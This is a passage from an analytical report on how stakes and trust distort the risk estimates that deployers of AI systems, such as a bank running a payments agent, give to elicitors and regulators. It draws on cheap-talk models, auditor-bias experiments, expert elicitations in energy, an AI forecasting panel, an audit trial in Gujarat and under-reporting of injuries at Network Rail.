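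Dean (2017), in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, gives an example that fits a deployer. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The regulator wants precautions that match the true risk, while the bank deploying the system wants precautions suited to a risk five percentage points lower. If the regulator believed exact figures, a bank that put the risk at 50% would report 45%. The regulator would learn to add five points, the bank would subtract more, and the regulator could soon no longer rely on exact figures. The bank can credibly report only which of at most three ranges the risk falls in, with boundaries at 8/15 and 13/15 when there are three.

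| Message | True risk | Width of the range | Regulator's best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 53% | 53 points | 27% |
| Medium | 53 to 87% | 33 points | 70% |
| High | 87 to 100% | 13 points | 93% |

A bank on the first boundary, at 53.3%, would like the regulator to act on 48.3%. That is halfway between the estimates for "low" and "medium", so the bank doesn't mind which it sends. Applying the same condition at each boundary makes every range 20 points narrower than the one below it, which is four times the difference in what the two sides want. With n messages and a difference of a, the narrowest range is 1/n − 2a(n − 1) wide. This is 13 points for three messages. For four it would be minus five points, so four messages are impossible.

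"Low risk" is therefore the bank's least informative message. Suppose the regulator instead divided the scale into equal thirds. A bank at 35% would want the regulator to act as if the risk were 30%, and it would get closer to that by saying "low" (read as 17%) than "medium" (read as 50%). Banks just above the line would keep saying "low" until the range it covered was so wide that they no longer gained by doing so. No bank wants to overstate its risk, so "high" can stay precise.

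Even a small difference in interests causes a lot of information to be lost. With these three messages, the regulator's typical error is about 13 points, although the two sides disagree by only five. If they disagreed by one point, the bank could usefully send up to seven different messages. At ten points it could send only two, and at 25 or more the regulator would learn nothing from the bank's answer. Surprisingly, *Noisy talk* finds that small random errors in communication can leave both sides better off in the same model, for almost every size of disagreement.

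These figures describe the most informative equilibrium. Dean notes that there is always another, in which the sender's messages are random and the receiver ignores them. A 90% chance of an unauthorised payment is also much less likely than a 5% chance, so the table is best read as a ranking of banks from safest to most dangerous. Even so, reassurance from a deployer with an interest in appearing safe should probably change the reader's mind less than a warning from it would.

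This model and the previous ones all let the bank say anything. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Sobel and Crawford's approach with models of verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but can't falsify it. The disclosure models fit questions about the bank's logs much better. If the regulator knows that the bank has a log of blocked payments and could easily share it, it's a bad sign if the bank refuses.

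### Sincere distortion

A stake can change what someone believes, whereas so far the head of payments has known the truth and chosen what to say. *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) includes both kinds of error in motivational bias. Its examples are contractors who deliberately understate costs to win a bid, and software teams who underestimate how long their work will take even when nobody gains from the error. The paper describes five types of motivational bias, and the table adds an example of each at the bank.

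| Bias | What people do | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of feeling | Let their liking for something colour their estimates | Clerks who enjoy using the agent think it safer |
| Confirmation | Unconsciously pick evidence that fits their belief | The head of payments studies the developer's test results and skims the log |
| Desirability of a positive event | Expect what they hope for | A shareholder is too sure that the next update will fix the fault |
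| Undesirability of a negative event | Raise estimates of harm to be cautious | A risk officer adds a safety margin at every step |
| Desirability of an option | Adjust estimates to favour the choice they prefer | A manager who wants to keep the agent judges its faults less likely |

Two of these biases have opposite effects, since a shareholder's hope lowers the estimated risk and a risk officer's caution raises it. Even a sincere distortion therefore doesn't always favour the developer. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt consider all five biases hard to correct. They found only anecdotal evidence for the last one, although it is the most relevant to a deployer that has already chosen its system.

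Professional training may not protect people from these biases. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, asked why accountants had approved the misleading accounts of companies such as Enron. Auditors are meant to be independent, but the managers they check can hire and dismiss them. Moore and colleagues use the term "moral seduction" for the way pressures build up on auditors without their noticing. They argue that most auditors never decide to be dishonest.

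Moore and colleagues give the example of an auditor who lets a borderline practice pass in the first year. In the second year the client goes a little further, and the auditor says nothing because objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. In the third year the auditor approves a clear breach, hoping that the client will correct it, and by the fourth both are hiding what happened in earlier years. The bank could follow the same path if it dismissed ten blocked payments as early problems in the first year and then had to explain twenty in the second. This sequence is a hypothesis, but Moore and colleagues connect it to experiments on how people treat evidence.

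According to those experiments, people with a stake concentrate on evidence for the conclusion they want and examine contrary evidence more critically, even when both sides have the same information. This could matter in negotiations over a faulty system. Bedford, Quigley and Walls (2006) observe in *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* that manufacturers and their clients may use the same reliability data to support different sides of a decision.

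Moore and colleagues also cite evidence that people more readily accept someone else's biased proposal than make one themselves. A bank might accept a developer's estimate of 2% when it would have said 5% if asked for its own figure first. But in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), professional auditors judged a firm's figures either before or after giving their own, and the order made no significant difference. Asking for the bank's own figure first takes little effort and seems sensible, but it may not achieve much.

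Having to justify an answer can make the answer worse. If the head of payments has to defend it to a finance director whose views are obvious, the easiest course is to find reasons to agree with the director. Moore and colleagues recommend making people answerable to a respected audience whose views they can't guess. Nelson, a critic of their wider argument, wanted to trust the profession and collect more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was the greater risk.

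Experts' hopes can also influence their estimates during a well-run elicitation. Dallow, Best and Montague (2017), in *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation*, describe how the drug company GSK used expert judgement in more than 30 studies during 2015 and 2016. When data were scarce, experts without careful guidance sometimes gave the treatment effect they hoped for instead of the one they believed in. Many worked on the project or treated patients who needed the drug, so their interest was not only financial. Dallow and colleagues give no rate for this problem because they report experience rather than an experiment.

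They also found that the form used to collect estimates could make experts look more optimistic than they were. Some experts thought a drug might have almost no effect but was very unlikely to do harm. The form allowed only a curve with a single peak, and a peak near zero would have implied a real chance of harm, so these experts moved the whole curve towards larger benefits. A deployer's estimate could look self-serving for a similar reason, so an elicitor should check the form before suspecting the deployer of bias.

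### Why payment does less for a sincere error

The 2010 experiments by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman come closest to separating lying from self-persuasion. In one, 112 people worked in groups of four, playing the buyer of a company, the seller and an agent for each. All read the same information about the company. Afterwards, the agents privately told the experimenters what they thought it was worth. They earned an extra $3 if their answer was within $3 million of the $14 million estimated by a panel of eight professors.

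The buyers' agents gave an average of $9.8 million and the sellers' agents $17.6 million. Neither had an obvious reason to lie, because their clients would never see these figures. The agents had already seen their clients' valuations, but the difference remained after the researchers controlled for them. The agents knew that their role had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much. On average, the sellers' agents thought it had raised their figure by $0.89 million, and the buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million. Together, these estimates account for only about $1 million of the nearly $8 million gap.

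In a similar experiment, 57% of agents bet that their private valuation was within $1.5 million of the panel's, but only 25% of the valuations were. These results are good evidence that people can persuade themselves. They are weaker evidence about the effect of financial incentives, since $3 is a small reward for rethinking a valuation. The agents' pay schemes had no significant effect on their private valuations, but the experiment had only about nine agents for each combination of role and pay scheme, so it could easily have missed an effect.

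A scoring rule can't correct a respondent's mistaken belief. *Restoring Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Energy Markets with Prosumers* (2026) describes such a rule as controlling the belief someone communicates, "and not the quality of what they know". If the head of payments believes 4% when the evidence supports 10%, the quadratic rule still gives them an incentive to report 4%. Multiplying the bonus by ten only strengthens that incentive.

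Payment could still help indirectly. Boutilier notes that scoring rules also reward experts for putting effort into a forecast, so a bonus announced early might persuade the bank to count its blocked payments. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend scoring rules and imaginary bets to counter both wishful thinking and excessive caution. When experts give a figure that they say the true value is equally likely to be above or below, most still prefer to bet on one side. The analyst can then easily persuade them to move the figure until they are indifferent. The imaginary bets work by making experts think again, and they don't require real money.

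An elicitor could test for lying by varying the bonus. If the head of payments is lying in the way the formula predicts, doubling k will raise the report from 4% to 7%. The believed probability is then twice the second figure minus the first, or 10%. If the report stays at 4%, self-persuasion is more likely. Offering the two bonuses to different people at random would be better, because anyone asked twice will want to look consistent. Even then, a larger bonus might raise the reports by making people study the evidence more carefully.

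Comparing public and private answers is simpler. A large gap suggests that people are shading their public answers, but the absence of a gap is harder to interpret, because someone who doubts the promise of privacy will give the same figure twice. In an experiment, researchers could also tell some people which side they are on before they read the evidence and others afterwards. Deliberate lying should be about equally common in both groups, but selective reading can affect only those who knew their side before reading.

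The bank's conduct may be informative too. If it reports a 1% risk to the regulator but hires clerks and buys insurance as if the risk were 3%, it probably doesn't believe its own report. A search for incriminating emails is less useful. Moore and colleagues describe how members of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, looked for such a "smoking gun" at hearings on auditors in 2000, but an auditor whose bias was unconscious would never have written an incriminating email.

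## How much experts' answers differ by employer and paymaster

The best measurements of an affiliation effect come from energy research. Governments wanted to know what different kinds of energy would cost in 2030, so several research teams asked experts, and later papers pooled the answers and compared them by employer. The experts estimated costs rather than dangers, and the papers classify them only as academic, public-sector or industry, so a reader can't tell who owned shares in a manufacturer. The results still show how much answers can differ by employer, and in which direction.

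### Nuclear power

In *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations*, Anadon, Nemet and Verdolini (2013) pooled three studies with a total of 67 experts. Harvard had questioned 25 US experts online, the Italian research institute FEEM had questioned 30 Europeans online, and Carnegie Mellon University had questioned 12 US experts in person. Each expert estimated what a reactor would cost to build in 2030, excluding interest on loans, if governments spent a given amount on nuclear research. Most gave several estimates, for different reactors and research budgets, and the main analysis used 393 estimates.

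After allowing for differences in country, reactor type and research budget, industry experts expected reactor costs about 37% higher than academics did, and experts in public institutions expected costs about 15% higher. If an academic expected a reactor to cost $4 billion, a comparable industry expert would have expected about $5.5 billion. These percentages are converted from the coefficients 0.312 and 0.141 in a model of the logarithm of cost, and are more accurate than the approximations of 32% and 14%.

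Industry experts gave the highest cost estimates, though people who sell reactors might be expected to give low ones. Anadon and colleagues suggest that industry experts think more about the rising costs of labour, materials, licences and permits. Experts closer to recent construction were also more pessimistic when the study compared regions. US experts expected costs about 22% lower than Europeans did, possibly because Europe had built reactors more recently and had seen them run over budget.

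The result is less certain than its tiny p-values suggest. The model treats the errors in the 393 estimates as independent, but each expert gave about six estimates, and an expert who is pessimistic about one reactor is probably pessimistic about others. Also, only about 18 of the 67 experts worked in industry.

Employer also explained much less of the variation in the estimates than individual outlook did. The research budget, employer, country and reactor type together accounted for about 23% of it, and adding a separate term for each expert raised this to 62%. Estimates ranged from $506 to $14,156 per kilowatt, so swapping one industry expert for another could easily change an answer more than swapping an industry expert for an academic. When 17 of the experts met to explain their reasoning, only a few changed their estimates, all slightly.

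### Solar power

In *The effects of expert selection, elicitation design, and R&D assumptions*, Verdolini, Anadon and colleagues repeated the exercise for solar panels. They collected answers from 65 experts whom five teams had questioned between 2007 and 2011. Their main analysis used 39 of these experts, because the others' answers assumed that the world would install particular amounts of solar power. Employer made no significant difference to the experts' central estimates, their best or worst cases, or the width of the range between those cases.

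An earlier draft, *The impact of expert selection, elicitation design and R&D assumptions* by Anadon, Liu and colleagues, had found that private-sector experts expected lower solar costs than other experts did, although for central estimates only the difference from public-sector experts was statistically significant. When the analysis excluded the third of estimates that lacked a research budget in dollars, it was the public-sector experts who expected lower costs. For best-case costs, the difference was statistically significant both with and without those estimates, but in opposite directions.

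The later version used a different statistical model, which allowed for correlation between answers from the same person, and the effect on central estimates disappeared. The null result is therefore more credible than the draft's positive one. Employer may still affect solar estimates, because a sample of 39 experts could easily miss a moderate difference. Dividing an AI panel by employer will probably produce equally small groups and equally unstable results.

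How the teams asked the questions mattered far more than where the experts worked. Experts who met an interviewer gave central estimates about 60% lower than those who answered online. Some teams used interviews and others used online forms, so other differences between their studies may account for part of this gap. But an elicitor who interviewed deployers and sent academics a form could easily mistake the effect of the interview for an effect of the employer.

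### Five energy technologies

Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini (2016), in *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence*, combined 16 studies with 169 experts. The studies covered nuclear power, solar power, biofuels, electricity from plant material, and coal plants that capture their carbon dioxide. They measured confidence by the gap between an expert's high and low estimates, divided by the central one, with a narrower range meaning more confidence. By this measure, private-sector experts were generally more confident than academics and public-sector experts.

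In a draft from before peer review, Nemet and colleagues report that academics' ranges were about 12% wider than those of private-sector experts. Public-sector ranges were 6 to 8% wider, but this difference was even weakly statistically significant in only one of two models. The evidence for both gaps came mainly from nuclear power, which supplied nearly half the estimates. There, academics' ranges were about 21% wider and public-sector ranges about 17% wider, whereas none of the other four technologies showed a significant difference. The 2013 nuclear paper, however, had found no difference in confidence.

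A gap of 12% would hardly matter in practice. If a bank's head of payments put the chance of an unauthorised payment at 1% to 10%, a range 12% wider would run from 1% to about 11%. Interviews again had a larger effect than employers, since experts who answered in person gave ranges about 33% wider.

The draft also compares experts' best-case costs, meaning the cost that each expert thought had only a 10% chance of turning out lower. Which groups gave lower best-case costs depended on the technology.

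| Technology | Experts | Industry's best-case cost compared with academics' | Industry's best-case cost compared with the public sector's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 66 | Higher | Higher |
| Carbon capture | 8 | Higher, on weak evidence | No clear difference |
| Bioelectricity | 23 | No clear difference | Higher |
| Solar power | 39 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Biofuels | 24 | Lower | Lower |

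The nuclear result deserves the most weight, because it agrees with the earlier study's central estimates and comes from an analysis that allowed for repeated answers from the same person. Biofuels are the only one of the five technologies for which industry experts were the more optimistic group. An elicitor who raised industry experts' cost estimates, assuming that they are always too optimistic about their own technology, would have widened the disagreement about nuclear power.

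### Knowledge, interest and selection

Employers give people different knowledge as well as different interests. Verdolini and colleagues favour knowledge as the explanation for the contrast between nuclear and solar power. Between 2007 and 2011, people in the nuclear industry saw delays and rising costs, while people in the solar industry saw prices fall and markets grow. Both groups may have relied on what came most easily to mind.

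This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, which self-interest could also explain. A reactor manufacturer that wants orders would like people to expect low costs, but one that wants subsidies may prefer them to expect high costs. Academics aren't a neutral comparison group either. They gain when governments believe that research will make reactors cheaper, and whether it will was the question in two of the three nuclear studies.

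People also choose their employers. Someone who expects a technology to do well is more likely to take a job in it, so experts in industry and academia could already have disagreed before they were hired. A gap of 32% means that at least one group is wrong, but because the estimates were for 2030, none of these papers could check which.

In the earlier experiment, buyers' and sellers' agents all had the same information, but the sellers' agents gave valuations about 80% higher. A stake in the answer can therefore, by itself, produce a larger gap than the one between nuclear experts. But those agents were on opposite sides of a sale, while an industry expert and an academic may want much the same thing.

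Inside knowledge may raise a dual-role deployer's estimate of the risk, while its stake lowers the figure it reports. If its answer matched an ordinary customer's, the two effects might have cancelled out.

### Surveys about AI

The most useful comparison of employers in AI comes from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a panel of 339 experts, known as LEAP, that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. The panel includes highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The first three surveys, in 2025, asked for forecasts about AI's abilities, its use in science, and its adoption and social effects. Differences between the four groups were small and rarely statistically significant.

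The panel's experts disagreed mostly within these groups. A quarter of them gave AI a chance above 81% of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, and another quarter gave it less than 30%. Experts as a whole differed more clearly from the public than the four groups differed from each other. The median expert predicted that AI would assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, while the median member of the public predicted 10%.

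The null result is limited by the small size of the groups. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 57 industry professionals, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. When answers vary as widely as they did on the mathematics question, two groups of 60 could differ by ten percentage points through chance alone, so the panel could detect only a large gap between industry and the rest on such a question.

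The broad "industry" category could also hide the effect of a stake in a particular developer. Suppose 10 of the 57 industry professionals worked for companies that owned part of a developer, and each lowered a forecast by ten points. The group's average would fall by less than two points, which would be easy to miss. LEAP also does not list deployers as a separate group.

LEAP's questions were mostly about progress and adoption, and a stake may push answers on those topics in a different direction from answers about safety. An AI company's employee might gain from predicting rapid progress and lose from predicting accidents. Saeri and colleagues did ask about harm, but published no comparison by employer. LEAP's result is therefore mild evidence against a general "industry view" of AI, but little evidence of how a part-owner would judge the safety of a developer's model.

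Murphy and colleagues found a large gap between their panel's forecasts and those of the people who run the leading AI companies. Those leaders had predicted that human-level or superhuman AI would arrive between 2026 and 2029. The "rapid" progress scenario was the closest to some of the leaders' claims. The average expert gave only a 23% chance that the panel would describe progress as "rapid" in 2030, and a 28% chance that it would describe it as "slow".

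A chief executive has a far larger stake than most employees, so we would expect this gap if stakes distort forecasts. But the leaders see models before release, and people who expect rapid progress are more likely to found AI companies. The leaders were also speaking in public, where bold predictions attract investors and staff, while the panel was answering a survey. The comparison can't separate these explanations, and the leaders' forecasts could turn out to be more accurate.

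### Changing who pays the auditor

A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat separated the effect of payment from that of knowledge much better, because the researchers changed the payment arrangements themselves. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the factory and the regulator.

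The rules already required auditors to have relevant qualifications and get a new certificate every two years. Auditors could audit a factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban anyone who filed false reports. But regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type in the trial. Some auditors had probably not taken all the samples.

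Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 factories over two years. They randomly chose about half for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
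3. Independent engineers revisited a random 20% of the auditors' readings and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
4. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The other factories kept the old system. To compare the two systems, the researchers also sent engineers to some of these factories near the end of the second year, without warning the auditors.

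Under the old system, auditors falsely reported readings as below the legal limit in 29% of audits. Many of the false readings were only just below the limit, where they would look less suspicious than very low ones. Banks that understated their risk in the earlier model of approval thresholds also reported a figure exactly at the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to falsely report a reading as below the limit, a fall of about 80%.

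The average reading improved less. Under the old system, auditors reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations below what the engineers measured. The new system raised reported readings by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, closing 50% to 70% of the gap. The factories then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest sites.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 auditing firms worked under both systems at once. The improvement remained when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under one system with its own reports under the other. Because the same auditors, with the same training, reported differently under the two systems, this is much stronger evidence that incentives matter than any comparison between industry and academia.

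Factories knew when the auditor would visit and could run cleaner that day than later, which may explain some of the 29%. Duflo and colleagues expected factories to do this more under the new system, if anything, which would make the measured improvement smaller than the real one.

The trial also tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much of the effect came from changing the paymaster. The extra money may have mattered because it covered sampling costs. Duflo and colleagues give non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year, and they argue that the parts depend on each other. A factory could still bribe an auditor on a fixed fee if there were no inspections, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in work if factories chose their own auditors.

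The results are relevant to the earlier argument that auditors' bias is mostly unconscious. Duflo and colleagues saw their trial as a test of whether auditors' ties to their clients would outweigh a change in incentives, and reporting improved greatly. But an auditor who invents a reading knows it is invented, so much of the false reporting was probably deliberate. The new system also assigned auditors at random, which weakened their ties to clients. The trial therefore shows that incentives can reduce lying, but not how well they reduce sincere error.

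An auditor in Gujarat resembles an outside tester whom a developer hires and pays. A cloud company that sells computing power to a developer is in a partly similar position, because it could lose the developer's business. But the cloud company also uses or resells the developer's model, may own shares in the developer, and may suffer if the model fails. Researchers also could not randomly assign it to a different developer.

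The 80% reduction is most relevant to questions about records, because someone else can check the answers. Engineers can measure a factory's pollution again, and an inspector could likewise check a bank's count of blocked payments against its logs. Nobody can check a forecast of a rare accident this way, so it would be a mistake to expect the same improvement in probabilities.

### Credit ratings

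Credit ratings are closer to forecasts, since they are judgements of how likely a borrower is to fail to repay. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

This comparison is closer to a cloud supplier's position than the energy studies are, because the person judging the risk earns money from the company being judged. It wasn't an experiment, and the two agencies may have used different methods. But a constant difference in method would not by itself explain why the gap grew with the amount of business at stake. If the same pattern holds in AI, an elicitor should be more wary of a supplier that earns billions from a developer than of a supplier that earns a few thousand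 dollars.

People within one company can differ too. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied a single agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the size of the difference predicted later downgrades. A comparison by employer would have grouped both teams together. At a cloud company, the engineers who monitor a developer's model could differ in a similar way from the managers who sell it.

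## How trust in the developer and trust in the questioner act differently

Trust in the developer affects how hard people look for faults and how they explain the ones they find, while trust in the elicitor affects how much of this they tell the elicitor. Two engineers at the same cloud company, with the same job and number of shares, could give different answers because one has more faith in the developer or more confidence that the elicitor will keep the answer private.

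Trust can change an explanation even when the people giving it are careful and honest with themselves. Suppose the bank finds 30 payments that went wrong for no obvious reason, and either the agent or a clerk could have caused each error. An agent's mistake is twice as likely as a clerk's to leave the kind of log entry found for these payments. A bank that trusts the developer starts with a 10% chance that the agent caused each error, and should raise that to 18% after reading the log. A bank that starts at 50% should raise it to 67%. The trusting bank would therefore attribute about five of the 30 errors to the agent, and the sceptical bank 20.

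Neither bank has reasoned badly, and which is closer to the truth depends on how reliable the agent is. Either could find out by tracing the errors to their source. But the trusting bank sees less need to do this, so it may never get the evidence that would change its mind. The idea that deployers test less when they trust a supplier is a reasonable guess rather than a finding.

### Four combinations of trust

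In a hypothetical example, four banks run the same agent, which makes 100 mistakes a year at each bank. The banks that distrust the developer test thoroughly and find 80 of the mistakes, while those that trust it find 40. The banks that trust the elicitor report 90% of the mistakes they find, and the others report half. The table shows the predicted number of mistakes reported to the elicitor, based on these invented figures.

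| | Trusts the elicitor | Distrusts the elicitor |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the developer | Finds 40 mistakes and reports 36: an honest answer that is much too low | Finds 40 and reports 20: the most reassuring answer, with the least behind it |
| Distrusts the developer | Finds 80 and reports 72: the most accurate answer, and the most alarming | Finds 80 and reports 40: a low answer that the bank itself doesn't believe |

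The elicitor would get 36 reports from the bank that trusts both parties and 40 from the bank that trusts neither, but the two banks need different things. The first needs to test more, while the second already has the information and needs a reason to share it. From the counts alone, the elicitor might wrongly conclude that these banks had much the same experience, or that the bank with 72 reports has the worst agent.

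Real cases will be more complicated. A bank may over-report if it fears the elicitor will blame it for keeping quiet. If the developer sends out the questionnaire, it is also the elicitor, and a bank that distrusts it may find many faults but report few of them.

### Trust and perceived risk

People who trust those in charge of a hazard tend to see less danger in it. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that such trust is much easier to destroy than to build. In *Perception of Hazards*, Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000) asked 91 people to rate 25 hazardous technologies and activities. Participants who trusted the authorities saw less risk and more benefit in hazards that people knew little about, but trust was not significantly related to either for hazards that people knew well.

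If this carries over to deployers, trust in the developer should matter least for questions the bank can answer from its own logs and most for questions about things it can't see, such as whether the developer's next model will be safe.

A correlation between trust and perceived risk doesn't show which causes which. Trust may make a hazard look smaller, or years without an accident may have created the trust. Whether people like or dislike a technology may also affect how they judge both its risks and its managers. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, used British survey data on genetically modified food to compare these possibilities. They concluded that trust in the regulators was more a sign of people's attitude to the food than a cause of it.

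Trust in the developer can also rest on good evidence. If the developer has promised the bank 20 repairs and 19 worked, the bank should believe the next promise and lower its estimate of the risk. An elicitor who raised every trusting deployer's estimate, assuming that trust had misled them, would ignore that record.

An experiment can separate trust from a good track record by making a system more appealing without making it perform better. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) gave 1,256 online participants a financial decision-support system that seemed more human in some versions than in others. Designers make systems seem human with names, faces and a conversational manner. The participants judged how risky it would be to follow the system's advice.

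On average, people who found the system more human-like trusted it more and saw less risk in its advice. This held both for trust in its competence and for trust based on warmth. Among people who knew little about finance, a human-like system inspired more trust in its competence, which went with lower perceived risk, but among those who knew a lot, it went with higher perceived risk.

A friendly manner is not evidence of sound advice, so the extra trust was presumably unearned. Reani and colleagues varied the design but measured trust rather than varying it. Their analysis also starts from how human each participant found the system, which depends partly on the participant. The link between trust and perceived risk is therefore partly a correlation. The participants were also individuals weighing advice, whereas a bank that has run an agent for a year has far more evidence. Still, one reason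 to ask the payments team is that a polished demonstration might reassure them less than it reassures a chief executive.

### What business customers distrust

Customers can trust a developer in one respect and distrust it in another. A July 2026 column in Semafor describes growing mistrust between AI companies and their business customers, but the customers' worry is the commercial one that a developer will learn how their business works and then compete with them. Developers send engineers to help customers use their models, who return knowing how banks, retailers and manufacturers operate. Anthropic already sells products for law firms and design firms.

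At an investors' event, someone asked Anthropic's head of healthcare why customers should trust the company not to steal their business. He called it a fair question and said Anthropic was not trying to replace the companies in the market. OpenAI and Anthropic say they won't use customers' information to steal their business. The column reporting this relies on a handful of quotations, mostly from executives, so we can't tell from it how common this fear is.

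A bank with this fear might still think the developer's model is excellent. It could run the agent with few checks but refuse to show the developer its logs. If the only survey question were "How much do you trust the developer?", the answer would mix the bank's view of the model with its view of the developer's commercial intentions. Only the bank's view of the model has much effect on how it interprets an ambiguous failure.

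### How a regulator noticed missing accident reports

On Britain's railways, people withheld safety information because they feared how others would use it. Network Rail owns and maintains the tracks, bridges and signals. In 2010 it had about 35,000 staff, and another 65,500 people worked on its projects for contractors. The law required employers to report deaths and major injuries, such as most fractures. They also had to report lost-time injuries, the industry's term for lesser injuries that left someone unable to do their full normal duties for more than three days.

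The rail regulator noticed the problem by comparing two of the company's own figures. Small accidents are normally more common than serious ones, so a railway should record several lost-time injuries for each major injury. According to the *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011) by RSSB, the rail industry's safety body, this ratio fell from about three at the start of 2005/06 to about one by the end of 2009/10. RIDDOR is the set of regulations that requires the reports.

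A worker can hide a sprained wrist far more easily than an amputation. Meanwhile, injuries too minor to report to the regulator had risen from about 14 to 18 for each major injury. So the category that had shrunk was injuries serious enough to count against people but minor enough to hide.

In April 2010 the regulator asked Network Rail to explain the falling ratio. It had mentioned the ratio in papers for the two previous years, but had not highlighted it or requested any action. Network Rail's directors believed that their own safety measures, such as better gloves and a ban on using certain knives to strip cables, had reduced accidents. This was plausible, because gloves prevent more cuts than broken legs. But the directors had no formal audit of the data and accepted the explanation that suited them, much as the trusting bank might accept a convenient explanation for its odd log entries.

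The table shows the number of lost-time injuries per major injury in the two main divisions, after Network Rail had corrected the records it could. Most of the people injured in Maintenance were Network Rail's own staff, while most of those injured in Infrastructure Projects worked for contractors.

| Year | Maintenance | Infrastructure Projects |
|---|---|---|
| 2005/06 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 2006/07 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
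| 2007/08 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 2008/09 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 2009/10 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 2010/11, after a new briefing on the rules | 2.9 | 2.5 |

To estimate how many reports were missing, RSSB assumed a true ratio of between 2.7 and 3 lost-time injuries per major injury and subtracted the lost-time injuries on record. For example, if a division recorded 50 major injuries and 30 lost-time injuries in a year, a ratio of 3 would imply 150 lost-time injuries, so 120 reports would be missing. RSSB estimated that 500 to 600 reports were missing in the two divisions over five years, or 37% to 42% of those that employers should have made.

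The estimate depends heavily on the assumed ratio. RSSB based it on Maintenance's figures before they fell, ratios of 2.6 to 4.5 in earlier years, and the ratio of 2.7 after the new briefing. Construction companies reported only about two lost-time injuries per major injury, and by a rough calculation that ratio would halve the estimate. But Britain's workplace safety regulator thinks most industries under-report minor injuries too.

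When Network Rail reviewed five years of records, it could add only 76 lost-time injuries, because many files lacked the necessary details and the company could no longer follow up with the people involved. The figure of 500 to 600 is therefore an inference, although a plausible one.

### Why contractors feared losing work

RSSB attributed about 80% of the missing reports to Infrastructure Projects. Network Rail judged its contractors partly by their accident rate, the number of reportable accidents per 100,000 hours worked. The rate ignored severity, so a lost-time injury counted as much as a death. Most contractors had so few accidents that one more could push them past their target.

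Although no fixed accident rate disqualified a company from bidding, interviewees told RSSB that a poor rate made contracts harder to win and forced companies to bid lower. Network Rail had suspended the contractor Carillion from bidding in 2006 because of poor safety performance, and some people in the industry believed that Carillion had suffered partly for reporting honestly. Some contractors had an unwritten policy of not reporting. In other cases, Network Rail or a contractor paid injured people to return on light duties to avoid recording a lost-time injury.

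People on zero-hours contracts, which don't guarantee any work, did perhaps 80% of the contractors' jobs. They earned nothing while off sick, and they worried that nobody would hire them again if they reported an accident.

Some of the fears were exaggerated. After a reportable accident, the manager of the injured person's team had to travel to London to see a director. Managers expected a reprimand, although the meetings seem to have been group discussions about safety. Many workers also thought that time off after an accident would count against them under the attendance policy, although their managers could choose not to count it. A fair policy does little to encourage candour if respondents don't know about it or don't believe it.

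A respondent who could lose a contract has a stake in the answer, and how large that stake appears depends on how much the respondent trusts the questioner. A contractor who was sure that Network Rail would use reports only to prevent accidents would have had little reason to hide one. But Network Rail both collected the figures and awarded the work, so it was hard for contractors to be sure of this. An AI developer is in a similar position when it asks its own suppliers or resellers to report faults.

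These explanations come mainly from 81 interviews and from 36 people who contacted a confidential reporting line. RSSB says they are not a statistically representative sample. Of the 36, 31 thought under-reporting was a problem, but the notice had asked for examples of unreported injuries, so this proportion is weak evidence about the workforce as a whole. However, some line managers deliberately kept the notice from their staff, so RSSB probably heard from fewer people than it could have.

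### What the review found about bonuses

RSSB found no evidence that Network Rail's executives had manipulated the figures to protect their bonuses. The bonus formula contained no accident target, but a committee could adjust the result for safety. For 2009/10, it cut the directors' bonuses by a fifth, mostly for safety reasons, after several deaths. RSSB calculated that including the missing injuries would have raised a severity-weighted measure of risk to workers by only about 5.5%, and concluded that accurate reports would have made little or no difference to the committee's decision.

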